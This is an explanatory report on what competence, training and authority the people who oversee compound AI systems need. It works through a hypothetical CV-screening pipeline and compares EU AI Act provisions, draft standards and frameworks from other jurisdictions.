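# Competence requirements for people who oversee composed AI systems

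## Composed AI systems and the people who oversee them

In a composed AI system, two or more AI models, agents, tools or data sources jointly produce an output or an action. Engineers usually call this a "compound AI system". In a 2024 essay that AIhub republished, Zaharia and colleagues defined that term as any system that tackles a task with several interacting parts, such as repeated calls to a model, a retriever that fetches documents, or an outside tool. They contrasted it with a single model, such as one that predicts the next piece of a text. The vocabulary is still loose. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of methods for tuning such systems, treats "multi-agent system", "language model pipeline" and "language model program" as overlapping names for much the same thing.

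Cost is one reason to build systems this way. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, compared composed systems with single models on object detection, question answering and mathematical reasoning. The composed systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the single models' accuracy and cut response time by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%. A composed system can also do things that no model does alone, such as look up a document written yesterday or send an email.

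Someone has to watch software that can take actions such as sending email. An *overseer* is a person an organisation assigns to monitor a system in use and to correct, override or stop it. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its own work and picks the overseers. The *provider* is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.

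### Three common forms

The simplest composed AI system is a fixed chain, where each model's output becomes the next model's input in an order a programmer set. *Building effective agents*, a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of writing marketing copy and then translating it. Ordinary code can check the work between steps.

Another common form gives a single model a search index and tools. The system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) identifies it and chaining as the two dominant patterns in practice. Current models can write their own search queries and choose which tools to use, so the same system may handle two similar requests in different ways.

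The loosest form has an *orchestrator*, a component that splits a task, passes the parts to other components and combines the results. A plain program can do this job. In the version Anthropic describes, the orchestrator is a language model that works out the subtasks as it goes because they can't be listed in advance. The components under it are often agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies an agent as a system that plans, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without a human approving each one, changes things outside itself (such as a database entry), and adjusts its plan to the results. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "agentic AI" only for several such agents working together.

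Anthropic also separates workflows, in which code fixes the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. This distinction probably matters more to an overseer than the number of models. An overseer can learn beforehand where to look in a workflow, but has to reconstruct an agent's path from the record each time.

### One application, from upload to rejection

A hypothetical employer uses a recruitment system that resembles real ones and handles 600 applications a day. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams. Their paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describes a pipeline of five stages: parsing, encoding the text as numbers, scoring, shortlisting, and a final decision that stays with human recruiters. The hypothetical employer goes further by letting software send the rejections.

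An applicant uploads a CV to a composed AI system. Each part of the system is called a *component*. The first is a parser, which turns the free-form document into labelled fields for name, skills, employers, dates and education. Parsers also standardise the text. The one in *MSLEF* (2025), for example, rewrites dates in a single format, shortens "Python 3" to "Python", and enters "N/A" where a field is missing. (It also merges the outputs of several language models, so a component can itself be a composed system.) Next, a retrieval component fetches the criteria for the vacancy from the employer's files. A scoring model takes the fields and the criteria and returns a number from 0 to 100. An agent then ranks the candidates for each vacancy, passes the top of the list to a recruiter and emails rejections to the rest. A short program, the orchestrator, calls each component in turn and diverts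 one application in five to a human overseer before the agent may act on it.

That makes 120 applications a day. If one person reviews them all in eight hours without a break, each application gets four minutes. The other 480 go through without anyone reviewing them first.

The scoring model receives only the fields that the parser extracts from the CV. Suppose an applicant gives no end date for her current job. The parser correctly enters "N/A". The scoring model cannot calculate the length of a job without an end date, so it gives her no credit for it. The system rejects her even though each component has worked as its designers intended. This is a *compositional risk*, which arises from how components interact and would not be revealed by testing each one alone.

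An *intervention point* is a place in the workflow where a person can still change or stop what happens next. Here a person could correct a field before scoring, override a score before ranking, or hold an email before it is sent. The overseer can do these things only if the provider built the system to allow them. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) reports that most existing CV scorers produce a ranked list or a number and rarely give hiring managers detailed reasons for it. An overseer who sees a score of 31 beside a CV can suspect that something went wrong, but will struggle to tell which component caused it.

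The last technical term is *configuration*. Gravara and colleagues use it for the complete assignment of models to roles and values to every parameter, and they stress that changing any one element can affect the whole system's performance. Those elements include prompt templates, which are the standing instructions that wrap each input, and settings for how random a model's output is. Oversight needs a wider definition that covers the exact set of components, versions, permissions and connections in use at a given time. Overseeing an agent that may only draft rejections is very different from overseeing the same agent with permission to send them. And if someone in personnel replaces the criteria file, the same CV may score differently afterwards, even though no model has changed.

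Some direct evidence indicates that a system's arrangement affects its decisions separately from the model it uses. Gao (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, ran 600 constructed pairs of CV and job through two procedures. One was a single call to a model. In the other, an agent for the employer and an agent for the candidate exchanged evidence before a decision. With GPT-5.5, the share of applications that advanced rose from 33.3% under the single call to 39.3% under the two agents; with Claude Opus 4.7, it rose from 34.0% to 35.5%. The two agents also turned away some applications that the single call had advanced, so more decisions changed than these net figures show. Changing the single call's pass mark did not reproduce the two-agent choices. In repeat runs, applications that only the two agents had advanced got through again less often than those that both procedures had advanced,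 and the difference was clear with GPT-5.5. Because the applications were constructed, the percentages will not carry over to any actual employer. Still, an overseer who knows the model well but the arrangement poorly does not know which applicants the system is likely to advance.

### The overseer's neighbours

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer, where people do a job with the AI system, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. The recruiter who receives the ranked list and invites candidates to interview is a user, and belongs to the task layer. A developer, usually at the provider, builds and changes the components, and can fix the parser permanently but seldom sees the day's applications. An auditor examines the system and its records against set criteria and reports the findings, but does not operate the system.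 The manager who answers for the system, perhaps the head of recruitment, decides whether to use it at all and how many overseers to pay for, and may never open the review queue.

One person can hold two of these roles. In a small firm, the recruiter who wants a shortlist by Friday may also be the overseer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) warns that a person whom the process needs in order to run becomes partly a component of it and can lose the distance that oversight requires. One danger it names is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. An overseer shows this bias by reading the score and then approving the rejection without opening the CV.

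Dividing oversight among more people creates its own problems. Gaube and colleagues examine a hiring case in which one module transcribes recorded interviews and another scores the transcripts. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician monitors aggregate figures, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Documenting this arrangement revealed a risk that the division of responsibility between two designated overseers would be unclear. Gaube and colleagues reasonably count all of these people as oversight personnel, but the technician needs to read fairness statistics across many applicants while the hiring manager needs to judge one applicant, so a single competence requirement would not suit either of them.

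### Before, during and after

Before the agent acts, an overseer can set limits, such as barring it from rejecting anyone whose record contains an "N/A", or approve the particular action. Baum and Laux call a required approval a gate, because nothing happens until the person acts. During operation, the overseer is more like a switch. The system runs by default, and the overseer can step in and stop it. Afterwards, someone reads the week's logs and changes how the system will treat later applicants.

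Baum and Laux distinguish these by whether the person can act before the output takes effect, which matters more than how soon they act. A reviewer who checks the day's rejections at five o'clock is still in time if the agent sends them at six.

The overseer in the example is a gate for 120 applications and at most a switch for the other 480. Baum and Laux count only the switch as oversight in the strict sense, though they accept that one person may do both jobs. Their strictness is reasonable, because someone who clicks "approve" all day without judgement is overseeing nothing. But the two jobs are hard to separate in practice. The same person may approve one rejection, then meet three badly parsed CVs in a row and ought to halt the agent, so a competence requirement has to cover both jobs.

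It also has to account for the *reaction window*, the time between the first visible sign of a fault and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. If the agent emails a rejection as soon as the score arrives, the window for those 480 applicants is only seconds long, too short for even a skilled overseer to step in. If it holds the emails until evening, the overseer has hours. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and that people might need to set limits on these systems before deployment. Some failures that look like overseer incompetence are therefore design problems that more training will not fix.

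### Competence and its substitutes

*Competence* is the demonstrated ability to apply knowledge and skill to a stated task. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 22 May 2017 on the European Qualifications Framework* (2017) similarly defines it as a "proven ability" to use knowledge, skills and other abilities in work or study. It defines knowledge as the body of facts, principles, theories and practices of a field. An overseer may have enough knowledge to explain exactly how a parser works and still miss the blank field on the ninety-seventh application of the day.

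*AI literacy* is general knowledge of AI, its uses and its risks, not tied to any one system. Overseers need it, but an employer can promote it without establishing that anyone can perform a particular task. Under the EU's AI Act as amended in July 2026, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that each individual reaches a certain level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. A certificate of attendance at training is even weaker evidence of competence, because it shows only that someone was present.

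An overseer may have the competence to notice a fault or the authority to stop the agent, but not both. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to have competence, training and authority. The high-risk rules apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

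To show an ability, a person needs a task they could fail. One such task is finding a *seeded fault*, a known error that someone places in a test or in live work to see whether the overseer finds it. For example, the employer might add a CV with wrongly parsed dates to the queue. If the overseer catches it, that is evidence about one kind of fault in one configuration, on a day when the queue may have been short. The actual job is to review 120 applications, at four minutes each, from a system whose parts can change overnight. The test leaves open what the overseer must be able to do in that job and how anyone would know whether they can.

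## What law and standards require of an overseer

No law appears to set competence requirements specifically for people who oversee composed AI systems. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires organisations to put competent people in charge of "high-risk" systems, composed or not. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, that make a system high-risk. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I, or if it is a safety component of such a product.

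Article 14 of the AI Act governs how the provider builds the system, and Article 26 governs how the deployer staffs it. Neither puts a duty on the overseer personally. An overseer who repeatedly approves bad rejections has not broken the Act, although the employer who chose that person may have.

### What the provider must make possible

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* reproduces the oversight rules with their current dates. Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

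- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
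- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The items in this list are requirements on the product, though they read like skills. The provider of the recruitment system might meet the third by displaying the parsed fields beside the original CV, with reasons for the score. The deployer is responsible for ensuring that the overseer can understand that information.

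The list is still a useful starting point for competence requirements, since someone has to be able to use what the provider built. However, some items demand much more of the overseer than others. Being aware of automation bias requires little, but stopping a system safely is harder than it sounds when the system has several parts. If the overseer halts the scoring model while the agent still has forty rejection emails to send, the emails may go out anyway. The overseer has to know which component the stop button halts and what the others will do next.

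Article 14 refers to a system's capacities and limitations, but never to its architecture. Some knowledge of architecture still seems necessary for detecting anomalies in a composed system. The applicant whose CV had no end date scored badly because of how two components fitted together, and a low score doesn't look like an anomaly. To detect the fault, an overseer must know that the scoring model receives only the parser's fields. A lawyer could fairly argue that people can know a system's limits without knowing how it is built, as a driver can know a car's stopping distance without understanding the brakes, but that argument works better for a single model than for a composed system. The need for architectural knowledge is an inference from the text, and the Act doesn't specify how much is enough.

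Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), similarly starts its guide to Article 14 from the premise that nobody can monitor software without knowing how its makers designed and built it. The agency recommends training people in the design measures behind the system, the monitoring interfaces and the governance arrangements, including risk management, with an evaluation to check that they have absorbed the training. It also says that the people who make the final decision should know the business process the system supports. In its insulin pump example, AESIA asks for special attention in training whenever there is a new version of the data or the model.

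The agency also proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system produces wrong outputs to test whether people catch them. In one example, the insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. AESIA would allow these seeded faults only in test environments, because in live use they could lead to a real error.

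The guide is unusually concrete for an official document, but it is not legally binding. It predates the amendments of July 2026, after which AESIA planned to update it. It treats both worked cases, the insulin pump and a system for granting public aid, as single systems and sets no pass mark for the forced errors.

### What the deployer must arrange

Article 26(2) is the central provision for anyone who has to choose overseers. Under it, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

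Competence and training are separate items in that sentence, so proof of training does not prove competence. In the recruitment example, authority would mean that the overseer may hold the rejection emails without first asking the head of recruitment. Support might include enough time per application and a developer the overseer can reach by phone. All of this is interpretation, because the Act defines AI literacy but not competence, authority or support, and it sets no minimum level, test, qualification or refresher interval.

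The word "necessary" at least ties the requirement to a task. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, but Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. In effect, the provider describes what the overseer has to do, and the deployer works out what a person needs to do it. An employer with 120 reviews a day could reasonably set different requirements from one with ten, even for the same software.

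An article that covers exam marking, credit scoring and border control has to be somewhat flexible, but that flexibility leaves inspectors with little to measure against and makes weak evidence tempting. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams in practice point to an organisation chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person would notice a badly parsed CV.

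Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to monitor the system, a duty that is easy to overlook when writing a job description. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. The Act does not assign this duty to the overseer, but the overseer will often be the first person to notice signs of such a risk. Suppose the missing end date lowers the score of every applicant who currently has a job. Correcting one CV helps only that applicant, so the overseer also has to recognise the pattern and know whom to tell, which is a different skill from judging applications.

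The strictest staffing rule in the Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is the only paragraph of Article 14 that mentions competence, and it does not describe what the two people must be able to do. Requiring two reviewers guards against one person's lapse, but it helps much less if both have had the same inadequate training and look at the same misleading similarity score.

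### What the 2026 amendment changed

AI literacy is an obvious candidate for the meaning of "competence", which the Act leaves undefined. Recital 91, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, calls for "the necessary competence, in particular an adequate level of AI literacy", along with training and authority (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*). The German technology association VDE goes further and describes the competence in Article 26(2) as competence "according to Art. 4", the Act's article on AI literacy.

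If VDE's reading were right, the requirement on overseers would have become much weaker in the summer of 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July and in force three days later, replaced Article 4. The original article required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The new one requires them to support literacy but not to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They must still consider what their staff already know, where the system will be used and on whom.

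The reason given in recital 8 of the amending regulation is that strict obligations did not suit every type of provider and deployer and created an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The European Parliament and Council add that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whatever the law requires. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

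The Commission's original proposal would have moved responsibility for the AI literacy of staff entirely from companies to the Commission and the member states. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended that companies keep this responsibility and that any new duty on governments be added to it. The final text is a compromise that leaves companies with a softer duty.

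The legislator has a reasonable point about small firms. A bakery that uses a chatbot to draft letters gains little from documenting its staff's understanding of language models, and nobody had defined a "sufficient" level. But the recital refers to data on the burden without giving figures. The change matters most where the Act has no other rule about staff knowledge. For example, an agent that orders supplies for a factory may have no high-risk purpose. The Act then sets no competence requirement for the agent's overseer, and the employer need only take some measures to support AI literacy.

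For high-risk systems, VDE's reading looks too narrow. The words "in particular" in Recital 91 make literacy one part of competence. The sentence saying that no individual level is required refers to "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4, and the amending regulation did not change Article 26(2). An employer could therefore satisfy Article 4 with a well-designed course and still breach Article 26(2) by assigning someone who completed the course but cannot do the job.

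That breach is not yet possible because the amending regulation also postponed the high-risk rules. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay partly to late technical standards and partly to slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

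Some systems may be exempt for longer. If the recruitment system goes into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to its provider and deployer only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. (Where public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Composed systems change often, but the amending regulation does not specify whether a new scoring model or an extra tool is a significant change of design. An employer relying on this exemption would need to check every update closely, so appointing a competent overseer would probably be simpler.

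### Where one system ends

Articles 14 and 26 both concern "the high-risk AI system", so when several models and agents are linked, someone has to decide which of them belong to it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026, would classify the whole configuration as a single system where several AI systems form part of a larger one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The draft explicitly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The stated aim is to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts.

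In the recruitment example, a parser that only turns documents into labelled fields could, on its own, qualify for the Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The exemption no longer applies once those fields feed a score that decides who gets rejected. A component stays outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the individual case. A calendar tool that books a room after the recruiter has chosen whom to interview would probably qualify. A provider cannot take a system out of the category by adding a human reviewer, because the European Commission treats oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

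The draft covers only classification, and the European Commission promises separate guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers, but the draft still bears fairly directly on competence. If the parser, the scoring model and the agent together form the high-risk system, then "the relevant capacities and limitations of the high-risk AI system" in Article 14(4) are those of the whole combination. An overseer who understands only the scoring model therefore understands only part of what the Act refers to. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves room to argue about how deep that understanding must be. Nothing in the Act requires one person to know everything, since it refers to the people assigned to oversight in the plural. A deployer could divide the knowledge among several overseers, provided that at least one of them understands how the parts connect.

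Deployers who assemble their own systems may also take on the provider's obligations. According to the European Commission, this can happen to anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer who buys a general-purpose agent, connects it to a parser and lets it rank applicants may therefore have to provide both the oversight design features in Article 14 and the staffing in Article 26. Under the amended Act, the original provider must usually share information with such an employer, including known limitations and failure modes.

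Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (SRD Rechtsanwälte) reports no formal timetable for adopting them, while *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026) gives the end of 2026 as the expected date. Guidance on Article 26 could matter more to anyone choosing overseers. The July amendment requires the Commission to issue it but sets no date. Because the guidance is unsettled, deployers who set requirements now will probably have to revise them.

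The same amendment shows that the EU can tie competence to a type of technology. It lists codes for the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale, and one code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". According to Recital 43, the codes are meant to ensure that these bodies are fully competent for the systems they assess. There is no equivalent for the people who oversee the same agents every working day.

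### What the draft standards cover

Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard (one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal), the authorities presume that it complies with the corresponding legal requirements. The draft standard for human oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published it on 7 August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and invited comments until 7 October.

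Its public table of contents lists several topics that the Act omits or barely addresses. One heading, "Reaction timeframe", seems to correspond to the reaction window. Another, "Overload and conflict", is relevant to overseers who have only four minutes per application. The draft also provides for the review of oversight assignments and has a heading for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. These require different abilities, such as patience and some statistics for reviewing logs and speed for responding to alerts.

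Two headings directly concern competence. "Testing for automation bias" suggests a step beyond Article 14(4), which requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. It is unclear from the heading whether the interface or the person would be tested, and the difference is large. "Training material for designated persons" suggests that overseers will receive study material.

The draft's only heading that mentions competency requirements is for people who manually review biometric identifications, a group that Article 14(5) of the Act also singles out. No heading refers to architecture, agents or combinations of components, though individual clauses may still deal with them.

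The gap makes sense because the standard supports Article 14, which binds providers, whereas the duty to choose competent people falls on deployers. Even a finished prEN 18229-3 would therefore give a deployer no presumption of having met Article 26(2). It might still be useful as a description of the tasks for which the provider has designed the system.

The draft had not become a harmonised standard two weeks after the comment period closed. The European Parliament's overview *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for AI systems, on quality management, and says the rest are still under development. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, so an employer preparing for December 2027 would be unwise to wait for the final text.

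ISO/IEC 42105, an international document that was still a draft in 2025, is meant to provide guidance on human oversight of AI systems. It would contain recommendations, not requirements, so an auditor could not certify an organisation against it. Publication alone would not give it the legal effect of a harmonised European standard.

### Rules outside the EU

Singapore has addressed agents more directly than the EU, but without legal force. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's action, to train overseers to recognise common failures, and to audit whether the oversight works. It also recommends testing agents together as well as individually. Of the instruments compared here, it comes closest to linking what overseers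 learn with how composed systems fail, but it leaves organisations to decide how much skill is enough.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It covers industry standards for agents, open protocols that let agents work with one another, and research into agent security and identity. It does not cover the competence of overseers, although common protocols might eventually make agents' actions easier to follow. NIST's more general *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is more relevant. It calls on organisations to define, assess and document processes for the proficiency of operators and practitioners. Because this includes assessment, attendance at training would not be enough, but the framework is voluntary.

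Canada's binding *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board, requires federal departments to train employees in the design, function and implementation of an automated decision system so that they can review, explain and oversee it. Article 14 of the AI Act does not cover design. The amount of training the directive requires increases with the system's impact. At the highest level, it calls for recurring courses and a way to verify that employees have completed them, but it does not require a test of what they can do.

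| Source | Who is bound | What it requires or recommends | Does it address composition? | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Providers of high-risk systems | A system that enables overseers to understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop it | Not expressly | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Providers, through measures that restrict deployers of remote biometric identification | Separate verification by at least two competent people, with exceptions | No | 2 December 2027 |
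| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Not expressly | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 4 as amended | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Measures to support AI literacy, with no guaranteed individual level | No | 27 July 2026 |
| European Commission, draft classification guidelines | Nobody | Classification of linked systems with one high-risk purpose as a single system | Yes, including agents | None; draft of May 2026 |
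| AESIA, oversight guide | Nobody | Knowledge of design, training with evaluation, forced-error tests | No | None; guidance of December 2025 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Nobody | Headings on reaction time, overload, bias testing and training material; competency heading for biometric reviewers only | No heading on it | None; draft of August 2026 |
| Singapore, agentic AI framework | Nobody | Approval checkpoints, training in common failures, audits of oversight | Yes | None; voluntary, published January 2026 |
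| NIST, AI Agent Standards Initiative | Nobody | No competence requirement for overseers | Yes, through protocols between agents | None; announced February 2026 |
| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | Processes to define, assess and document operators' proficiency | No specific rule for overseers | None; voluntary, published 2023 |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Training in the system's design, function and implementation | No | Compliance required since April 2020 |

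## Defining the oversight task and checking that a person can do it

An employer looking for someone to oversee the recruitment system can base the competence requirement on the decisions the system makes. For each decision, the employer can work out what a person would have to notice, know and do to correct it. This is a better starting point than a job title, because asking what a senior recruiter ought to know about AI tends to produce a long list of subjects and no way of telling which ones matter.

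No law prescribes this procedure, but most of its parts appear in a template that Gaube and colleagues published in 2026 for documenting human oversight. The template has fields for the overseers' abilities, authority, responsibilities and intentions. Other fields cover the signals overseers receive, how they interpret them, how often they monitor and how they can intervene.

### From decisions to abilities

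The analysis begins with a list of every decision the system makes, including steps not usually called decisions. For example, when the parser enters "N/A" for a missing date, it determines what information about that job reaches the scoring model. The employer then marks the intervention points and records what the overseer sees at each one, what the overseer may do without asking anyone, and how long the overseer has. The employer can sensibly specify the knowledge and skill required only after completing these steps.

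A description of an oversight task can easily leave out the overseers' authority. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that scores recorded interviews, and describe its overseers' training and duties but not what they are authorized to do. A technician may "stop the AI evaluation module", but it is unclear whether the technician needs permission first. Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control example does specify that controllers and supervisors can override a recommendation immediately. They let users skip template fields that don't apply, but a deployer choosing overseers should always specify authority. The deployer should also add a field for the reaction window, because the template records how often people monitor but not how soon they must intervene.

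For the recruitment system, the completed analysis might look like this, assuming that the agent sends rejections ten minutes after ranking:

| Decision | What the overseer sees | What the overseer may do alone | Time available | Knowledge needed | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parser fills in the fields | Parsed fields beside the original CV | Correct a field and request a new score | Until the overseer releases the case | How the parser marks missing or unclear entries | Comparing the two and finding the difference |
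| The retrieval component selects the criteria | Name and version of the criteria file | Put the vacancy on hold | Until the overseer releases the case | Which criteria the employer approved | Noticing criteria that do not fit the vacancy |
| The scoring model gives a score | The score and the fields behind it | Override the score and record a reason | Until the overseer releases the case | Which fields the model receives and how blanks affect the score | Judging the application independently of the score |
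| The agent rejects an applicant whom nobody has reviewed | A list of waiting rejections | Hold all outgoing emails | Ten minutes from ranking | What the agent does with waiting emails when another component stops | Recognising a pattern across cases and stopping the right component |
| The orchestrator chooses which applications to send for review | The share and type of applications selected | Request an extra sample | Until the end of the day | How the program makes its selection | Noticing groups of applicants who rarely reach the queue |

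The employer can turn each row into a requirement that a person might fail to meet. The first row might become "finds a wrong or missing field by comparing it with the CV, corrects it and requests a new score, within the time allowed for one review", which is much easier to check than "understands the parser". The employer can also leave out whatever no row requires, such as knowledge of how engineers train a language model.

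The employer has to fill in the second column from the actual screen, because manuals often describe more than an overseer can see. Gaube and colleagues set three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. Training helps with the second and third, but even a skilled overseer cannot compare the original CV with the parsed fields if the CV is not on the screen.

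In a composed system, the most useful signals are often about what passes between components. In the hiring example, poor audio leads to transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language is not English. The scoring module may then give an applicant a lower rating because the transcript is bad. Gaube and colleagues give the hiring manager a warning tool that tracks transcription errors and audio quality, but the manager still has to know that a high error rate is a reason to distrust the score.

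### Whether the work fits into the day

An eight-hour day without breaks allows four minutes for each of the 120 reviews. Suppose the employer times experienced recruiters doing everything the table requires and finds that each review takes five minutes. The day's reviews would then take ten hours.

After breaks, meetings and reports, an overseer may have six usable hours. The number of overseers needed is:

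reviews per day × minutes per review ÷ usable minutes per overseer = 120 × 5 ÷ 360 ≈ 1.7

One overseer can properly complete only 72 of the 120 reviews, so the employer needs two overseers. To finish all 120 alone, an overseer would have to spend three minutes on each instead of five, and would most likely save the time by not opening the CV. A manager who checked only the number of completed reviews would not notice the problem.

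A single overseer also cannot keep up with the queue. If applications arrive evenly through the day, one joins the queue every four minutes, but the overseer takes five minutes to finish each one and so falls further behind with every case, even without a break. From about twenty minutes into the shift, each new case is more than ten minutes old by the time the overseer finishes it. A case that arrives at the end of the day will wait almost two hours.

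The agent cannot act on queued applications until the overseer has reviewed them, so the applicants at immediate risk are the 480 whom nobody reviews. Suppose the overseer opens a case at three o'clock and finds that a missing end date has ruined the score. If that case joined the queue at half past one, the agent has already emailed most of the people it has since rejected for the same reason, because the reaction window is ten minutes and cases wait ninety minutes in the queue. Teaching the overseer more about parsers would not lengthen the window or shorten the wait.

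A second overseer would remove most of the queue but would not fully solve the problem, because one odd score rarely looks like a pattern. Suppose the missing date affects one applicant in twenty, or 30 a day. About six of them reach the reviewers, roughly one every 80 minutes. If the reviewers need three such cases before they suspect a common cause, about eight unreviewed applicants with the same gap also receive scores in the 160 minutes between the first case and the third. The employer needs to hold the emails longer or have a signal that shows the pattern sooner, such as the average score of applicants with a blank field.

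These figures assume steady arrivals and identical cases. Real applications come in bursts and some CVs are much harder to check than others, so an employer should treat the result as a minimum. The calculation is still worth doing first because it takes almost no effort and can rule out a staffing plan before anyone attends a course.

### Who in the team must know what

An employer with two or more overseers can divide the knowledge between them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer correct or stop individual outputs. Those in the systemic layer look for patterns over days or weeks and have the system redesigned or retrained. Those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. In the recruitment example, the two reviewers could form the real-time layer, a technician the systemic layer and a compliance officer the compliance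 layer.

Both reviewers need everything in the table that bears on a single case, and both must be able to hold the emails. Neither has to know how to repair the parser, because a developer on call can supply that knowledge as long as the reviewers can hold the emails while they wait. If the developer usually answers within half an hour and the emails leave after ten minutes, a reviewer who cannot hold them may get the advice after they have gone. Whether the employer can leave a subject to a specialist therefore depends on the reaction window as well as the subject's difficulty.

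Giving each component its own expert leaves a gap in oversight. If the employer asks about the applicant who gave no end date for her current job, each expert will correctly confirm that their own component worked as its designers intended. She lost her chance of an interview because nobody was responsible for checking what a blank in one component means in the next.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a similar fault in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents analyse videos of walking fruit flies. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so if an agent moves data between the two languages without allowing for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible, but each label may describe the wrong moment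 in the fly's movement. A Python expert and a MATLAB expert could each approve their own half without noticing the shift.

The employer can close this gap by listing the handovers as well as the components. In the recruitment system, the parser passes fields to the scoring model, the retrieval component passes criteria to the scoring model, and the scoring model passes scores to the agent. Someone should be responsible for checking each handover. At least one person on every shift should also be able to follow a single application from upload to email and explain what each component received and passed on. That person doesn't need to know the parser as well as its developer does, but cannot specialize in only one part. If the employer can afford only one such person, the other reviewers must be able to halt the system safely until that person is available.

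### What competence can and cannot supply

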